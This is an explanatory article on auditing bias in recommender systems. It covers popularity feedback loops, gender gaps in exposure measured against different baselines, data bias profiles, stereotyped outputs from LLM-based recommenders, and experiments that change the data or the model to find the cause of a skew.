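Suppose the log now counts plays, starting with 80 of X and 40 of Y. In each round, each of the 100 users plays one item, and engineers then retrain the one-dimensional model, which recommends X to everyone. Half the plays follow the recommendation. If the other half reflect fixed tastes and split two thirds to X and one third to Y, X gets about 83 of every 100 new plays. Its share of the log rises from 67% to 82% after ten rounds and levels off at 83%. If the other half instead split in proportion to each item's share of the log, as they might when users pick from a chart, X reaches 88% after ten rounds and continues towards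 100%.

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, give a general formula for one round:

rise in the data's average popularity = K × θ / (D + K).

D is the number of interactions already in the data, K is the number added from recommendations, and θ is the average popularity of the recommendations minus that of the data. In the four-song example, θ is 65 − 53.5 = 11.5. If each song's popularity score stays fixed, adding ten plays from recommendations to the 100 in the log raises the log's average popularity by 10 × 11.5 / 110, or about 1. The average keeps rising only while θ is positive, which the derivation assumes in every round, and θ would be zero for a recommender that reproduced the skew in the data without adding to it.

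### What simulated users do

Researchers seldom have access to a live platform for long enough to watch a feedback loop develop, so most of them simulate one. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, created communities of 100 artificial users with known tastes. They tested each recommender with a single round of training and with retraining at every step. They measured how many items each user had in common with the user most similar to them, and compared this overlap with the overlap under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's tastes.

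After a single round of training, users became slightly more alike, but the effect faded. With repeated training, every recommender except a random one made users more alike than the ideal recommender did, without making them better off. The users who became most like their neighbours generally benefited least. Matrix factorisation and a recommender based on item attributes made users about equally alike, but matrix factorisation concentrated consumption on fewer items. An auditor should therefore measure similarity between users separately from the concentration of consumption, which the Gini index measures.

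The artificial users have fixed tastes, choose one item at each step and never repeat one. They know, on average, 98% of an item's value to them before choosing, but the order of the list still affects them strongly. In the main version, a user picks the tenth item over the first only if it seems more than six times as appealing. Chaney and colleagues report that their results also held under other assumptions about rank. *T-RECS*, a simulation tool described in a 2021 paper of the same name, includes a version of the experiment that researchers can build on.

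Mansoury and colleagues started with real ratings from 6,040 MovieLens users and ran three recommenders for 20 rounds. The average popularity of the recommendations rose with all three, and the share of films that appeared in anyone's list fell. The change was steepest for a matrix factorisation model trained to rank items. The recorded tastes of women, who had supplied a quarter of the ratings, moved further from their starting point than men's did.

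In this simulation, however, the chance that a user accepts a film depends only on its place in the list. A horror fan accepts a romance ranked first as readily as a romance fan does. Because users never reject a film for not suiting their tastes, the simulation probably overstates how quickly a real log would change. Mansoury and colleagues make clear that the drift is in the system's record of people's tastes, not in the tastes themselves.

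*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) simulates online shopping and gives users more independence. It uses five years of purchases by 2,191 Amazon customers. A simulated customer buys from the recommendations with a set probability and otherwise chooses from a separate group of items, of which 40% are generally popular, 40% come from the customer's own history and 20% are new to the customer.

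The loop spread each customer's purchases more evenly but concentrated total sales on fewer items. Both can happen at once. If ten people each buy a different book, the top title has 10% of sales. If they all then buy the same bestseller too, each person's purchases are more varied, but the bestseller has 50% of sales. The extra variety came mainly from medium and heavy buyers. Only some recommenders made customers' purchases more alike.

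The simulation's assumptions about customers could also account for part of any concentration, because popular items make up 40% of the set even for customers who ignore the recommendations. An auditor who relies on such a simulation should compare it with a run in which nobody follows the recommendations. Concentration does not grow in every simulation. Klimashevskaia and colleagues cite one from 2015 in which some algorithms reinforced popularity bias over time and others reduced it.

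### Evidence from live services

Klimashevskaia and colleagues describe a large experiment at a North American online retailer in which a recommender increased sales of niche products but increased sales of popular products even more. Sales as a whole became less diverse, as in the simulations. The experiment compared shoppers with and without recommendations, so it shows that a recommender can concentrate demand but not that the effect grows with each retraining.

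Barlacchi and colleagues cite field studies in which recommendations broadened what each person chose, and others in which they narrowed it, including studies of music listening. In an audit of YouTube, bots followed chains of recommended videos, which became more popular and drifted off topic along the way. But bots have no tastes, and the audit measured where existing recommendations lead rather than the effect of retraining. In a two-week trial on an Austrian newspaper's website, by contrast, recommendations based on articles' content reduced popularity bias among anonymous readers, though two major public events during the trial make that result hard to interpret.

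Researchers have run few long-term tests of corrections for feedback loops. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, screened 347 papers for methods tested over several rounds of simulation or with live users. Only 24 papers qualified, 22 of them about recommenders. Of the 24, fourteen used only simulations, seven used only live tests and three used both. Three of the ten studies with live users reported a fairness measure such as the Gini index, while most reported only performance measures such as click rates. A company could therefore find that a correction preserved clicks and still not know whether it slowed the loop.

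Stoecker and colleagues also point to simulations in which a correction worked at first but failed in the long term. They add that a loop can help if it brings a high-quality item to more people.

To detect a feedback loop in a live service, an auditor needs each item's share of interactions and recommendation slots from before and after several retrainings, along with the date and version of each model. A comparison group that receives no personalised recommendations helps separate the recommender's effect from changes in taste. If song A's share of plays rises from 70% to 80% in both groups, listeners may have come to like it more, but if it rises only among people who receive personalised recommendations, the recommender is the more likely explanation.

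## Comparing how groups of people fare in the data and in the output

A recommender that favours popular items may also favour the people who make them. If men recorded most of a music service's hits, favouring hits can skew recommendations towards men, even if the data doesn't include gender. An auditor can check for this by comparing groups of people instead of groups of items. The arithmetic is simple, but the auditor has to choose an outcome and a baseline, and often has no record of who belongs to which group.

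### Users and creators

An auditor compares groups of users, such as listeners, by the quality of the recommendations they receive, and groups of creators, sellers or job candidates by how often the system shows them or their work to others. A service can recommend music well to women and still rarely play women artists, so the auditor has to test the two separately.

Suppose a recommender finds 30% of men's hidden plays and 24% of women's. The ratio of the women's figure to the men's is 24/30 = 0.8. If three quarters of the users are men, the overall figure is 28.5%, which doesn't show the gap. Other measures can also differ between groups. *Analyzing Item Popularity Bias of Music Recommender Systems* (Lesota, Melchiorre and colleagues, 2021) found that most of the recommenders tested on listening histories from Last.fm, a music website, intensified popularity bias for women.

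### One share and four baselines

For creators, the basic measure is the group's share of the recommendations divided by its share of some baseline. Ekstrand and Kluver (2021), in *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation*, studied this with data from several book sites, including GoodReads, where readers rate books and add them to virtual shelves. They trained several recommenders on the data and produced 50 recommendations for each of 1,000 readers. The figures below come from their 2019 preprint, so they may differ slightly from those in the final article, and they cover only books whose author's gender is known.

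With one matrix factorisation model, women wrote 44.6% of the books in the average reader's recommendations.

| Baseline | Women's share | Ratio for the recommendations | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books in the Library of Congress | 22.7% | 44.6 / 22.7 = 1.96 | Are women more visible than in publishing as a whole? |
| Books in the GoodReads data | 37.7% | 44.6 / 37.7 = 1.18 | Do women get more places than if the site picked books at random? |
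| All interactions in the log | 48.2% | 44.6 / 48.2 = 0.93 | Do women get as large a share as they have of all reading activity? |
| The average reader's history | 44.8% | 44.6 / 44.8 = 1.00 | Do readers get the mix they already choose? |

The same recommender therefore seems to favour women, disadvantage them or treat them neutrally, depending on the baseline. The last two baselines differ because each interaction has equal weight in the log, so the most active readers dominate it, whereas each reader has equal weight in the average history. The auditor should use the average history to find out whether the model changed the skew in its data, because the figure for the recommendations is also an average over readers.

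For three other recommenders trained on the same log, women's share was 42.2%, 43.7% and 49.1%. Changing only the algorithm moved that share by about seven percentage points, and the skew was larger or smaller than in readers' histories depending on the algorithm.

Catalogue baselines also change over time. Waldfogel (2023), in *The Welfare Effect of Gender-Inclusive Intellectual Property Creation*, reports that women published a third as many books as men in 1970, or a quarter of the total, but the majority by 2020. A shop that sells mostly new books therefore needs a different baseline from a second-hand shop. None of these baselines determines what women's share ought to be, and Ekstrand and Kluver make no claim about that.

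An average can also hide what happens to individual readers. Ekstrand and Kluver therefore estimated how strongly each reader's history affects that reader's recommendations:

odds of a woman author in the recommendations = c × (odds in the reader's history)^s.

If s and c are both 1, readers get exactly the mix they read. If s is 0, everyone gets the same mix. With s = 0.5 and c = 1, a reader whose history is 80% women has odds of 4 to 1 and gets recommendations with odds of 2 to 1, which is 67% women. A reader whose history is 20% women gets 33%. The two readers average 50% women in both their histories and their recommendations, although each gets a more even mix than they read.

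Most of the models had an s above 0.5 when they learned from all interactions. When they learned from star ratings, s was much smaller, and a reader with an evenly balanced history would get more books by men. Ekstrand and Kluver also reordered the lists to include about as many books by women as by men. This reduced accuracy by only 2% to 7% for the GoodReads models trained on all interactions, so a company could not easily defend a large gap as necessary for accuracy.

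### An equal share in worse places

Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021), in *Break the Loop*, found a case in which women had their expected share of the recommendations but appeared lower in the lists. They used Last.fm data on solo artists listed as female or male in a public music database. Women were about 23% of the artists and had 25.3% of the listening. A matrix factorisation model gave them 25.4% of the places in its top-ten lists, so by share alone it matched the data almost exactly.

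On average, however, 6.8 places came before the first woman in a list, and only 0.6 before the first man. In a random order, the expected number of men before the first woman is (1 − p)/p, where p is women's share of the artists. With p = 0.233 this gives 3.3, which matches the result for a recommender that picked artists at random. Higher places usually get more clicks, so two groups with equal shares of a list can still get unequal exposure.

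The model may have ranked women lower than men within each list, or women may have been concentrated in a few listeners' lists. Suppose three listeners each get nine men followed by one woman, and a fourth gets seven women and three men, with a woman first. Women have 10 of the 40 places, or 25%, and an average of 6.75 men come before the first woman. If the fourth listener mostly plays women and the others mostly play men, the lists may simply reflect their tastes. An auditor can tell these explanations apart by comparing each list with that listener's most-played artists.

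A group's large share of recommendations can also go to very few of its members. When Ferraro and colleagues recommended the most popular tracks to everyone, women got 67% of the places, but only 130 different tracks by women appeared. The matrix factorisation model gave women 29% of the places but included 18,825 of their tracks. An auditor should therefore report both a group's share and how many of its members appear.

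Ferraro and colleagues also interviewed nine artists, seven of them men. All nine wanted platforms to promote women's music, although most opposed steering listeners towards particular styles. The researchers then simulated 20 rounds of retraining in which the software moved every male artist down seven places. Women's share rose almost two percentage points above their share of the original listening, and ranking accuracy fell by 4.9% on average. The simulated users played everything in their top ten, which real listeners would not do. In a later simulation, described in *It's Not You, It's Me*, Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer varied how users choose and found that the reordering method affected fairness over time more than the users' behaviour did.

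### Under-representation, wrong labels and attribute proxies

A gap between groups can come from several faults in the training data. On the job site from the first section, women may be *under-represented*, meaning the log contains too few of them. The site may also have *label bias*, meaning its labels are wrong more often for one group. If the site labels a match "good" only when an employer replies, and employers ignore some well-qualified women, those women count as bad matches. The data may also contain *attribute proxies*, which are features that reveal a protected attribute. A first name or a women's football club on a CV can reveal gender even if the site has no field for it. These proxies differ from the proxy for a goal, such as watch time, which engineers choose deliberately.

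Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, added these faults in controlled amounts to seven datasets on subjects such as income, employment, crime and medical images. They removed members of a disadvantaged group from the training data, or changed some of the group's positive labels to negative, and tested the models on unaltered data. They measured attribute proxies by how well a second model could identify the group from the other features. The measure was AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect identification.

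In this table, the gap is the share of actual positives that the model finds in the advantaged group minus the share it finds in the disadvantaged group. A gap of 0.08 means that, for every 100 actual positives in each group, the model misses eight more in the disadvantaged group.

| Data and disadvantaged group | Original gap | Whole group removed | A fifth of positive labels changed | All positive labels changed | Strength of attribute proxies |
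|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, women | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Chest X-rays, women | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Reoffending, African Americans | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Employment, people not recorded as white | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

Label bias did the most harm. In the income data, changing a fifth of women's positive labels widened the gap as much as removing every woman did. Removing 80% of the women widened it only from 0.08 to 0.09. Ceccon and colleagues tested eight combinations of dataset and group, and removing the whole group significantly widened the gap in only two of them.

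Attribute proxies, the features that reveal a person's group, made the effect of label bias worse. If a model can infer who is a woman, it can learn that women's labels are usually negative and apply the error only to them. Otherwise, the wrong labels tend to lower its predictions for everyone, so the gap between groups grows less. When the researchers removed the strongest proxies, label bias had a smaller effect.

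With a fifth of the positive labels changed, six of the eight gaps were smaller when the training data left out the disadvantaged group altogether. This suggests adding badly labelled data about a group can hurt its members, but most of these differences were smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion.

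The models in these experiments classify people and images, so the finding on under-representation may not hold for recommenders. A model trained only on men's incomes can still use a woman's education and occupation to predict hers. But matrix factorisation learns a song's embedding from the people who play it. If the log contains no plays of songs by women, the model has no data for learning those songs' embeddings. So missing data is probably a greater danger to creators on a music service than to the groups in these experiments.

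To help auditors find these faults, Ceccon and colleagues propose a *data bias profile* with three numbers:

- *Representation*: the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's. In the income data, 68% of the people are men, so the value is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36.
- *Label bias*: how much better a model separates positive from negative cases for the advantaged group. It averages two AUC differences. One compares the model's results within each group, and the other compares its results on pairs with one person from each group.
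- *Attribute proxies*: the AUC of a model that predicts group membership from the other features.

In most tests, each of the three measures rose when the researchers added the matching fault and stayed roughly level when they added another. An auditor can calculate all three without a clean dataset. But the profile doesn't define how high a value is too high, and the label measure hardly responded in the reoffending data. The profile also can't distinguish wrong labels from real differences between groups, so an auditor who finds a high value should have people check a sample of labels from each group.

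### Gender in podcast embeddings

Deleting a sensitive field doesn't remove the information if a recommender can learn it from behaviour. In *Evaluation Framework for Understanding Sensitive Attribute Association Bias in Latent Factor Recommendation*, Beattie, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested this on a podcast recommender at Spotify, where they work. They call it *attribute association bias* when embeddings become associated with an attribute such as gender. They trained the model once with users' gender as a feature and once without it, then tried to predict gender from the embeddings of 9,500 women and 9,500 men, so guessing would be right half the time.

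| What the classifier used | Model trained with gender | Model trained without gender |
|---|---|---|
| The user's embedding | 99.3% correct | 82–83% correct |
| The average embedding of three podcasts from the user's history | 83.2% correct | 82.9% correct |

Removing the gender feature made the users' embeddings reveal less about gender but had almost no effect on what the podcasts' embeddings revealed. The researchers also found that sports podcasts were associated with men and true crime podcasts with women. Without the gender feature, the associations weakened by 22% for sports and 19% for true crime, but both remained significant.

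The study examined embeddings, not the final lists, so it doesn't show that Spotify gave anyone bad recommendations. More women than men listen to true crime, so a model that learns listening habits will also pick up some information about gender. The danger is greater when engineers reuse embeddings for another purpose. If a company used podcast embeddings to choose job advertisements, it could pass on information about gender even if the second system had no gender field.

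### Candidates for jobs

Recruitment shows why the baseline should sometimes include only part of the catalogue. Suppose a database has equal numbers of women and men, but 100 women and 200 men are qualified for an engineering post. A recommender lists 16 of these women and 50 of these men. Across the whole database, a woman's chance of being listed is 16/50 = 0.32 times a man's. Among qualified candidates, the ratio is 16% / 25% = 0.64. The second calculation is called *conditional demographic parity*. It is a fairer test of the recommender, but it depends on who counts as qualified. If employers require experience that they seldom let women gain, this ratio will hide part of the problem.

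*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) applies this measure at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. The portal's recruiters search a database of over 180,000 CVs for suitable candidates. Since 2023, they have started with a list of recommended candidates, which they can use or skip. The study covers 58,765 vacancies over 27 months.

American regulators use 0.8 as a rule of thumb for an acceptable ratio, though Kaya and Bogers caution that it may not suit Europe. Recruiters who worked without the recommendations produced lists that were fairer by gender than the recommender's, and the results were fairer still when recruiters deliberated more. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations and then searched for more people themselves.

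That last result doesn't prove that combining people and software makes recruitment fairer. Recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, partly based on the industry and the difficulty of the vacancy, so the two sets of jobs may differ. The training labels may also have gaps. The recommender learned from candidates' replies to recruiters, but 71% of the people contacted never replied, and people whom no recruiter contacted had no chance to reply.

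Other studies of recruitment suggest that engineers' choices can also contribute to bias. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) cites research on Chinese job boards in which recommenders that used gender as an input produced systematic gaps between women and men. Yadav (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, compared text-embedding models for the recruitment company Randstad. One method of extra training significantly increased gender bias on a standard test that uses short biographies, while another had no detectable effect on the same base model. The test measures associations in text, not who gets recommended for a job, but the results give auditors a reason not to assume that data alone caused a gap they find.

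### Changing only the description of the user

A new user has no history, so a recommender built on a language model may rely on whatever they mention about themselves. In *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting*, Andre, Dyer and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving models a list of 500 films, songs or universities and asking for the best 20 for a particular user. They changed only the description of the user, for example from no description to "a girl", and averaged the results over five runs.

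Action films made up these shares of the recommendations from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google:

| Description of the user | Action films |
|---|---|
| None | 35.0% |
| "a boy" | 40.5% |
| "a male" | 32.0% |
| "a female" | 18.0% |
| "a girl" | 14.8% |

On average, a user with no description got seven action films out of 20, and a user described as "a girl" got three. Because everything else stayed the same, the wording very probably caused the difference. But the test can't show which training texts produced this association in the model, especially since developers rarely document pretraining data.

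The audit also measured how much two lists overlap. It calculated bias as 1 minus the share of all the different items that appear in both lists. If two lists of 20 films share 12, there are 28 different films, and the score is 1 − 12/28 = 0.57. This measure counts every change as bias, including changes the user may welcome, such as more Japanese films for someone who describes themselves as Japanese. Language models can also give different answers to the same request, so an auditor should first compare repeated lists for the same description and use that score as the baseline.

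It also matters what a model recommends when it has no description of the user. In that case, the larger Gemma 3 12B chose Western films for 91.3% of the places, compared with 22.0% when the user was "a Japanese" and 96.0% when the user was "an African". To judge the first figure, an auditor would need the share of Western films among the 500. Telling the model that the user was an action film fan made the lists for different groups more alike, so some of the stereotyping may fade once a service knows more about a person.

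Andre and colleagues tested only small open models, and larger ones may behave differently. *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes* (2026) changed the gender of fictitious jobseekers and asked ChatGPT-5 to suggest a job, an industry and three adjectives for each. Gender had no significant effect on the job or industry but did affect the adjectives. The test could have missed a small effect on the job or industry, so it doesn't establish that the model treats women and men alike in those suggestions.

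### When nobody recorded the group

All these comparisons require knowing who belongs to which group. That information is often missing, and privacy law may restrict the collection of data such as ethnicity. At Jobindex, 41% of the people in the database had stated their gender, software or staff had inferred it for another 36%, and it was unknown for 23%. In the GoodReads data, Ekstrand and Kluver could find the author's gender for only about 35% of books. Known women wrote 13% of all the books, so women's true share could in principle be anywhere from 13%, if men wrote all of the remaining 65%, to 78%, if women did. Those extremes are unlikely, but the researchers didn't know whether the missing authors were more often women or men.

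Estimating gender fills these gaps but can change the result. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Recommender Systems with Explicit Feedback* (2021) inferred gender from authors' first names and dropped books whose authors the software couldn't classify. It estimated that women wrote about half of the remaining Amazon books. Ekstrand and Kluver used library records and found 30.6% for Amazon. The two studies also used different versions of the data and different filters, so how they determined gender may explain only part of the difference.

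Even random mistakes in labelling people's gender distort a comparison. Suppose a service recommends 100 of 1,000 women artists and 200 of 1,000 men, a ratio of 0.5. Software that infers gender from names mislabels one in ten of each group. The group labelled "women" now contains 900 women and 100 men, and the service recommends 90 + 20 = 110 of them. In the group labelled "men", it recommends 180 + 10 = 190. The ratio becomes 110/190 = 0.58, so the gap looks smaller than it is.

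Estimating gender from behaviour can exaggerate the differences between men and women. Suppose 80% of men and 20% of women on a podcast service mostly play sports podcasts. If software classifies all of these listeners as men and everyone else as women, the figures become 100% and 0%. Beattie and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem. The users their classifier misclassified had listening histories closer to those typical of the other gender. An auditor who relied on such a classifier would miss the people whom stereotyped recommendations fit worst.

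Ekstrand and Kluver object to inferring gender at all, because the methods reduce identity to names or faces and often reinforce stereotypes. The official library records they used also had problems, since they listed authors only as male, female or unknown and so left out or misgendered those who are neither male nor female.

The main argument for collecting group data is that a company can't measure a gap between groups it can't identify. Utrecht University's *Music recommendation algorithms are unfair to female artists* calls the lack of data beyond women and men a "massive obstacle" to research and action. The podcast study adds that leaving out gender does not stop a model from learning it, so a company without the data can't check for an association that the model may still use.

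Opponents can reply that sensitive data may leak, and that a company that holds it may be tempted to use it in recommendations, which can result in gaps like those on Chinese job boards. Ferraro and colleagues also cite a study in which women tended to oppose using gender in course recommendations, because it made the software less likely to suggest science courses to them.

These objections apply more strongly to using group data as a feature than to using it in a test. A company can ask a sample of people to volunteer their gender, store the answers separately and let only the auditors use them. Ceccon and colleagues recommend saving such scarce data for evaluation instead of training. With answers from 1,000 women and 1,000 men, auditors could estimate to within about three percentage points the share of each group who find their recommendations useful. But that margin covers only random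 error. People who distrust the company may be both less likely to answer and less satisfied with its recommendations, so the auditor should report how many declined and compare their activity with that of the people who answered.

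## Testing whether the data is the cause

Suppose an auditor finds that songs by women make up 30% of the plays in a music service's log and 30% of its recommendations. The model may have copied the skew in its data, but the figures could also match for other reasons. An engineer may have written a rule that holds back new artists, many of whom are women, or an earlier version of the recommender may have created the skew in the log. To establish cause, the auditor has to change one part of the system, keep the rest the same and see whether the recommendations change.

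Petrov (2026) notes in *Algorithmic bias in Recommender Systems* that a skew can come from the data, the recommendation pipeline or the evaluation, and that having so many components makes the cause hard to pinpoint. Auditors can easily overlook the evaluation because they usually design it themselves.

### A link that comes from the test design

In the doctoral thesis *Bias in book recommendation*, Daniil (2026) repeated three studies of popularity bias that had reached different conclusions about films, music and books. For each item, Daniil compared how often people had rated or played it with how often a recommender suggested it. The measure was a correlation, which is 1 if the two numbers rise together in a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation.

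The music study had hidden a fifth of each person's data and let the recommender choose only from those hidden items. With this design, the correlation on MovieLens averaged 0.85 across 11 algorithms. When the recommenders could choose any film that wasn't in the person's training data, the average fell to 0.28. For one kind of matrix factorisation, the correlation fell from 0.80 to −0.05.

The restricted design alone creates most of the link. In the book data, the average person has rated about 14 books, and about three of those ratings are hidden. The recommender has ten places to fill and only those three books to choose from, so it recommends all three, whatever scores it gives them. Popular books are among more people's hidden ratings, so they appear in more lists. A program that scored books at random would show the same pattern, and an auditor could mistake that pattern for evidence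 that a model had learned to favour popular books.

The way a researcher defines groups can also reverse a result. Daniil grouped listeners by the share of popular artists in their histories. With this grouping, one algorithm's recommendations to listeners with niche tastes were 120% more popular than the artists they already played, compared with 87% for mainstream listeners. When the groups depended instead on how closely each listener's history matched that of a larger population, the figures were 66% for niche listeners and 122% for mainstream listeners.

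### When biased selection reverses the skew

Even when the evaluation is sound, an auditor can't assume that a bias in the log will reappear in the same direction. Rambachan and Roth prove this with a model in which police officers search pedestrians who seem likely to be carrying contraband, and a data scientist trains a program on the search results to predict who is carrying it.

The reversal depends on three assumptions:

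- The data contains an outcome only for people whom the police searched.
- The officers discriminate by applying a lower threshold to black people. They search a white person if the estimated chance of finding contraband is at least *c*, and a black person if it is at least *c* − τ, where a larger τ means more bias.
- The officers use relevant information that the data doesn't contain, such as how the person was behaving.

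Rambachan and Roth also assume that the officers record the results correctly. Under these conditions, the program predicts a lower risk for black people the more biased the officers are against them. Officers search white people only if they are behaving suspiciously, so the white people in the data carry contraband more often than similar white people in general. If officers search black people with much less reason, the black people in the data are closer to the average, and fewer of the searches of black people find contraband.

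Discrimination by employers produces fewer records about the group, but the result is similar. If a manager hires black applicants only when they seem exceptional, the black employees in the data will be unusually productive. A program trained on employees' productivity will then rate black applicants more highly than it would have if the manager had been fair.

This invented example applies the argument to videos. Two groups of videos, A and B, each have quality spread evenly from 0 to 1, where quality is the chance that a viewer will like the video. Editors can judge quality, and they show videos from group A if their quality is above 0.5, but videos from group B only if it is above 0.8. The data doesn't record quality, and the model's only input is the group a video belongs to.

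| What the model learns to predict | Group A | Group B | Group the model favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes, using only videos that editors showed | 0.75 | 0.90 | B |
| Likes, counting every unshown video as zero | 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 | 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.18 | A |
| Whether editors showed the video | 0.50 | 0.20 | A |

The true average is 0.5 for both groups. If the editors raised the threshold for B to 0.9, B's average over shown videos would rise to 0.95, but its average with unshown videos counted as zero would fall to 0.095. The added discrimination would therefore help B in a model trained only on shown videos and hurt it in a model that counts unshown videos as zero. Rambachan and Roth prove more generally that a program inherits the bias if it predicts the human decision or treats missing outcomes as zero.

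An auditor therefore needs to know how engineers treated items that users were not shown. LinkedIn trains its feed on posts that users saw, which is the approach in the first row of the table. The second row covers the approach of researchers who treat every missing interaction as a dislike.

Bias reversal doesn't make a model fair. In the illustration, the model that favours B overestimates B's average quality by 0.40 and A's by 0.25. It also doesn't help the makers of B videos with a quality between 0.5 and 0.8, who lost the audience that equally good A videos received. Rambachan and Roth compare programs trained on more and less biased decisions, but take no position on whether any of those programs is fair.

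The reversal may also be weaker in recommenders than in policing. A log often reflects the choices of an earlier ranking program, and if engineers stored everything that program used, no hidden information remains. A new model with the same information could learn each shown video's quality correctly, whichever group the video belonged to. Counting unshown videos as zero would still cause inherited bias, because an unshown B video with a quality of 0.7 would count as 0, while an equally good A video that was shown would count as 0.7. The theorems also assume unlimited data. If a group has very few records, a model's estimates for it may be poor for that reason alone.

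Rambachan and Roth tested their argument with data on over 350,000 police searches in New York from 2008 to 2013. They treated the officers' stated reasons as the hidden information and deleted selected searches to simulate different degrees of bias. As the simulated bias grew, the program trained on the outcomes of searches placed fewer black people in the riskier half, while programs that predicted the search itself, or treated missing outcomes as zeros, placed more black people in that half. This confirms that the mechanism can work with realistic data, but it doesn't show that real police data behaves this way, because the researchers created the bias according to their own model.

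### Changing the data and keeping the model

The most direct test is to alter the suspected fault in the data, retrain the same model and compare the recommendations, as Podstawski did by correcting the misnumbered graphs in HuggingBench. Because results vary by chance, the auditor should train each version several times and include a control. If the test removes 50,000 suspicious rows, for example, another run should remove 50,000 random rows, because losing data can itself change the recommendations. In *Less Data, More Questions*, Bufi, Paparella and colleagues study this effect by reducing datasets in ways that privacy law encourages and measuring how accuracy and fairness change.

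Mansoury, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation*, used tests of this kind to examine two skews together: popular items receive a disproportionate share of ratings, and high ratings are overrepresented. In data from MovieLens, Goodreads, Yelp and Google's business reviews, the high ratings were concentrated on the popular items. They call this combination *multifactorial bias*, because both the item and the value of the rating affect which ratings enter the data.

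To test whether the high ratings contribute to unequal exposure, the researchers changed the top ratings of the most popular items to the lowest possible rating. On MovieLens, for example, every 5 given to a popular film became a 1. Each film kept the same number of ratings, so its popularity by that measure did not change. They then retrained a matrix factorisation model, repeating the test for groups ranging from the most popular 1% of items to the most popular 50%.

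As the altered group grew, the model recommended a wider range of items and spread its recommendations more evenly, but its accuracy fell. This shift in recommendations shows that the model responds to the values of ratings as well as their number. The original ratings may still have been right, since a popular film may deserve its high ratings. The fall in accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the ratings withheld from the model to measure it favour popular items too.

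Replacing fives with ones is useful as an experiment but would make a poor repair. As a milder alternative, Mansoury and colleagues replace each rating with its percentile among the ratings of the same item:

percentile = 100 × position ÷ (number of ratings + 1).

The position comes from sorting the item's ratings from lowest to highest, and equal ratings all take the last position among them. Here are two invented films:

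| Film | Ratings | Percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Popular | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10, 40, 40, 40, 90, 90, 90, 90, 90 |
| Obscure | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 20, 60, 60, 80 |

A rating of 4 for the popular film becomes a percentile of 40, whereas a 3 for the obscure film becomes 80. The average rating was 4.4 for the popular film and 2.0 for the obscure one, but their average percentiles are closer, at 64 and 55. The model can still learn who liked a film more than other viewers did, but it loses most of the information about which film people liked better overall.

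Mansoury and colleagues tested this on six algorithms and the four datasets. They measured equality of exposure as 1 minus the Gini index, and it rose in nearly every case. The effect on accuracy varied. On Goodreads, four of the six algorithms improved in both accuracy and equality of exposure. On Google's reviews, one algorithm's accuracy fell by 1.2% while its equality of exposure rose by 18%. On MovieLens, an algorithm that relies on similar users had a 7.6% drop in accuracy and a 76% rise in equality of exposure.

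Mansoury and colleagues describe such losses as negligible compared with the gains, but a company might not consider 7.6% negligible. Exposure can also remain very unequal despite large relative gains. In one MovieLens test, they combined the percentiles with a second program that reorders lists to include neglected films. Equality of exposure reached 0.05, about eight times the 0.006 for a version trained on ordinary ratings, but this still corresponds to a Gini index of 0.95.

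The method needs many varied ratings for each item. If an item has only two ratings, or everyone gave it a 3, the percentiles contain little useful information. The researchers chose relatively dense datasets to avoid this problem and left tests on sparser data for future work. The method also does not apply to models that learn only from clicks, because there are no ratings to transform.

Daniil's experiments with synthetic data support the finding that rating values matter. Daniil kept the 88,552 user-book pairs in a version of Book-Crossing, a public dataset of book ratings, and replaced the ratings with invented ones in five ways, so the number of ratings per book never changed. The table gives the popularity lift for two recommenders, one that predicts a user's ratings from those of similar users and one that uses matrix factorisation.

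| Invented ratings | Similar users | Matrix factorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +65% | +75% |
| Everyone tends to like popular books | +592% | +743% |
| Everyone tends to dislike popular books | −13% | −31% |
| Only the most active fifth of users like popular books | +297% | +647% |
| Only the most active fifth of users dislike popular books | +43% | −53% |

How strongly these recommenders favour popularity therefore depends both on how popularity is spread across the books and on whether people like the popular ones. Active users also have a large influence because they supply so many ratings. Daniil acknowledges that the invented tastes are extreme. The experiments also adjusted some model settings for each version of the data, so the ratings were not quite the only thing that changed.

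### Changing the model and keeping the data

The reverse test is to train different models on the same data, as Ekstrand and Kluver did with their book recommenders. Daniil shows that the results can differ widely even when the algorithm has the same name.

LensKit and Cornac are two widely used programs for building recommenders. Both offer matrix factorisation with optional corrections for generous raters and well-liked items, but they use different procedures to find the embeddings. Daniil trained models in each program, with and without the corrections, on three real datasets, including one from the consumer review site Epinions, and measured the popularity lift.

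| Data | Cornac, no corrections | Cornac, with corrections | LensKit, no corrections | LensKit, with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book-Crossing | −69% | −40% | −59% | +47% |
| MovieLens | +35% | +36% | −14% | +8% |
| Epinions | −54% | +20% | −54% | +402% |

A researcher who tested only Cornac would conclude that matrix factorisation favours popular items on MovieLens but not on Book-Crossing. With LensKit and the corrections, the lift is greater on Book-Crossing than on MovieLens. No dataset or program in the table is biased towards popular items in every case, so the claim "this data causes popularity bias" is incomplete without the model and its settings.

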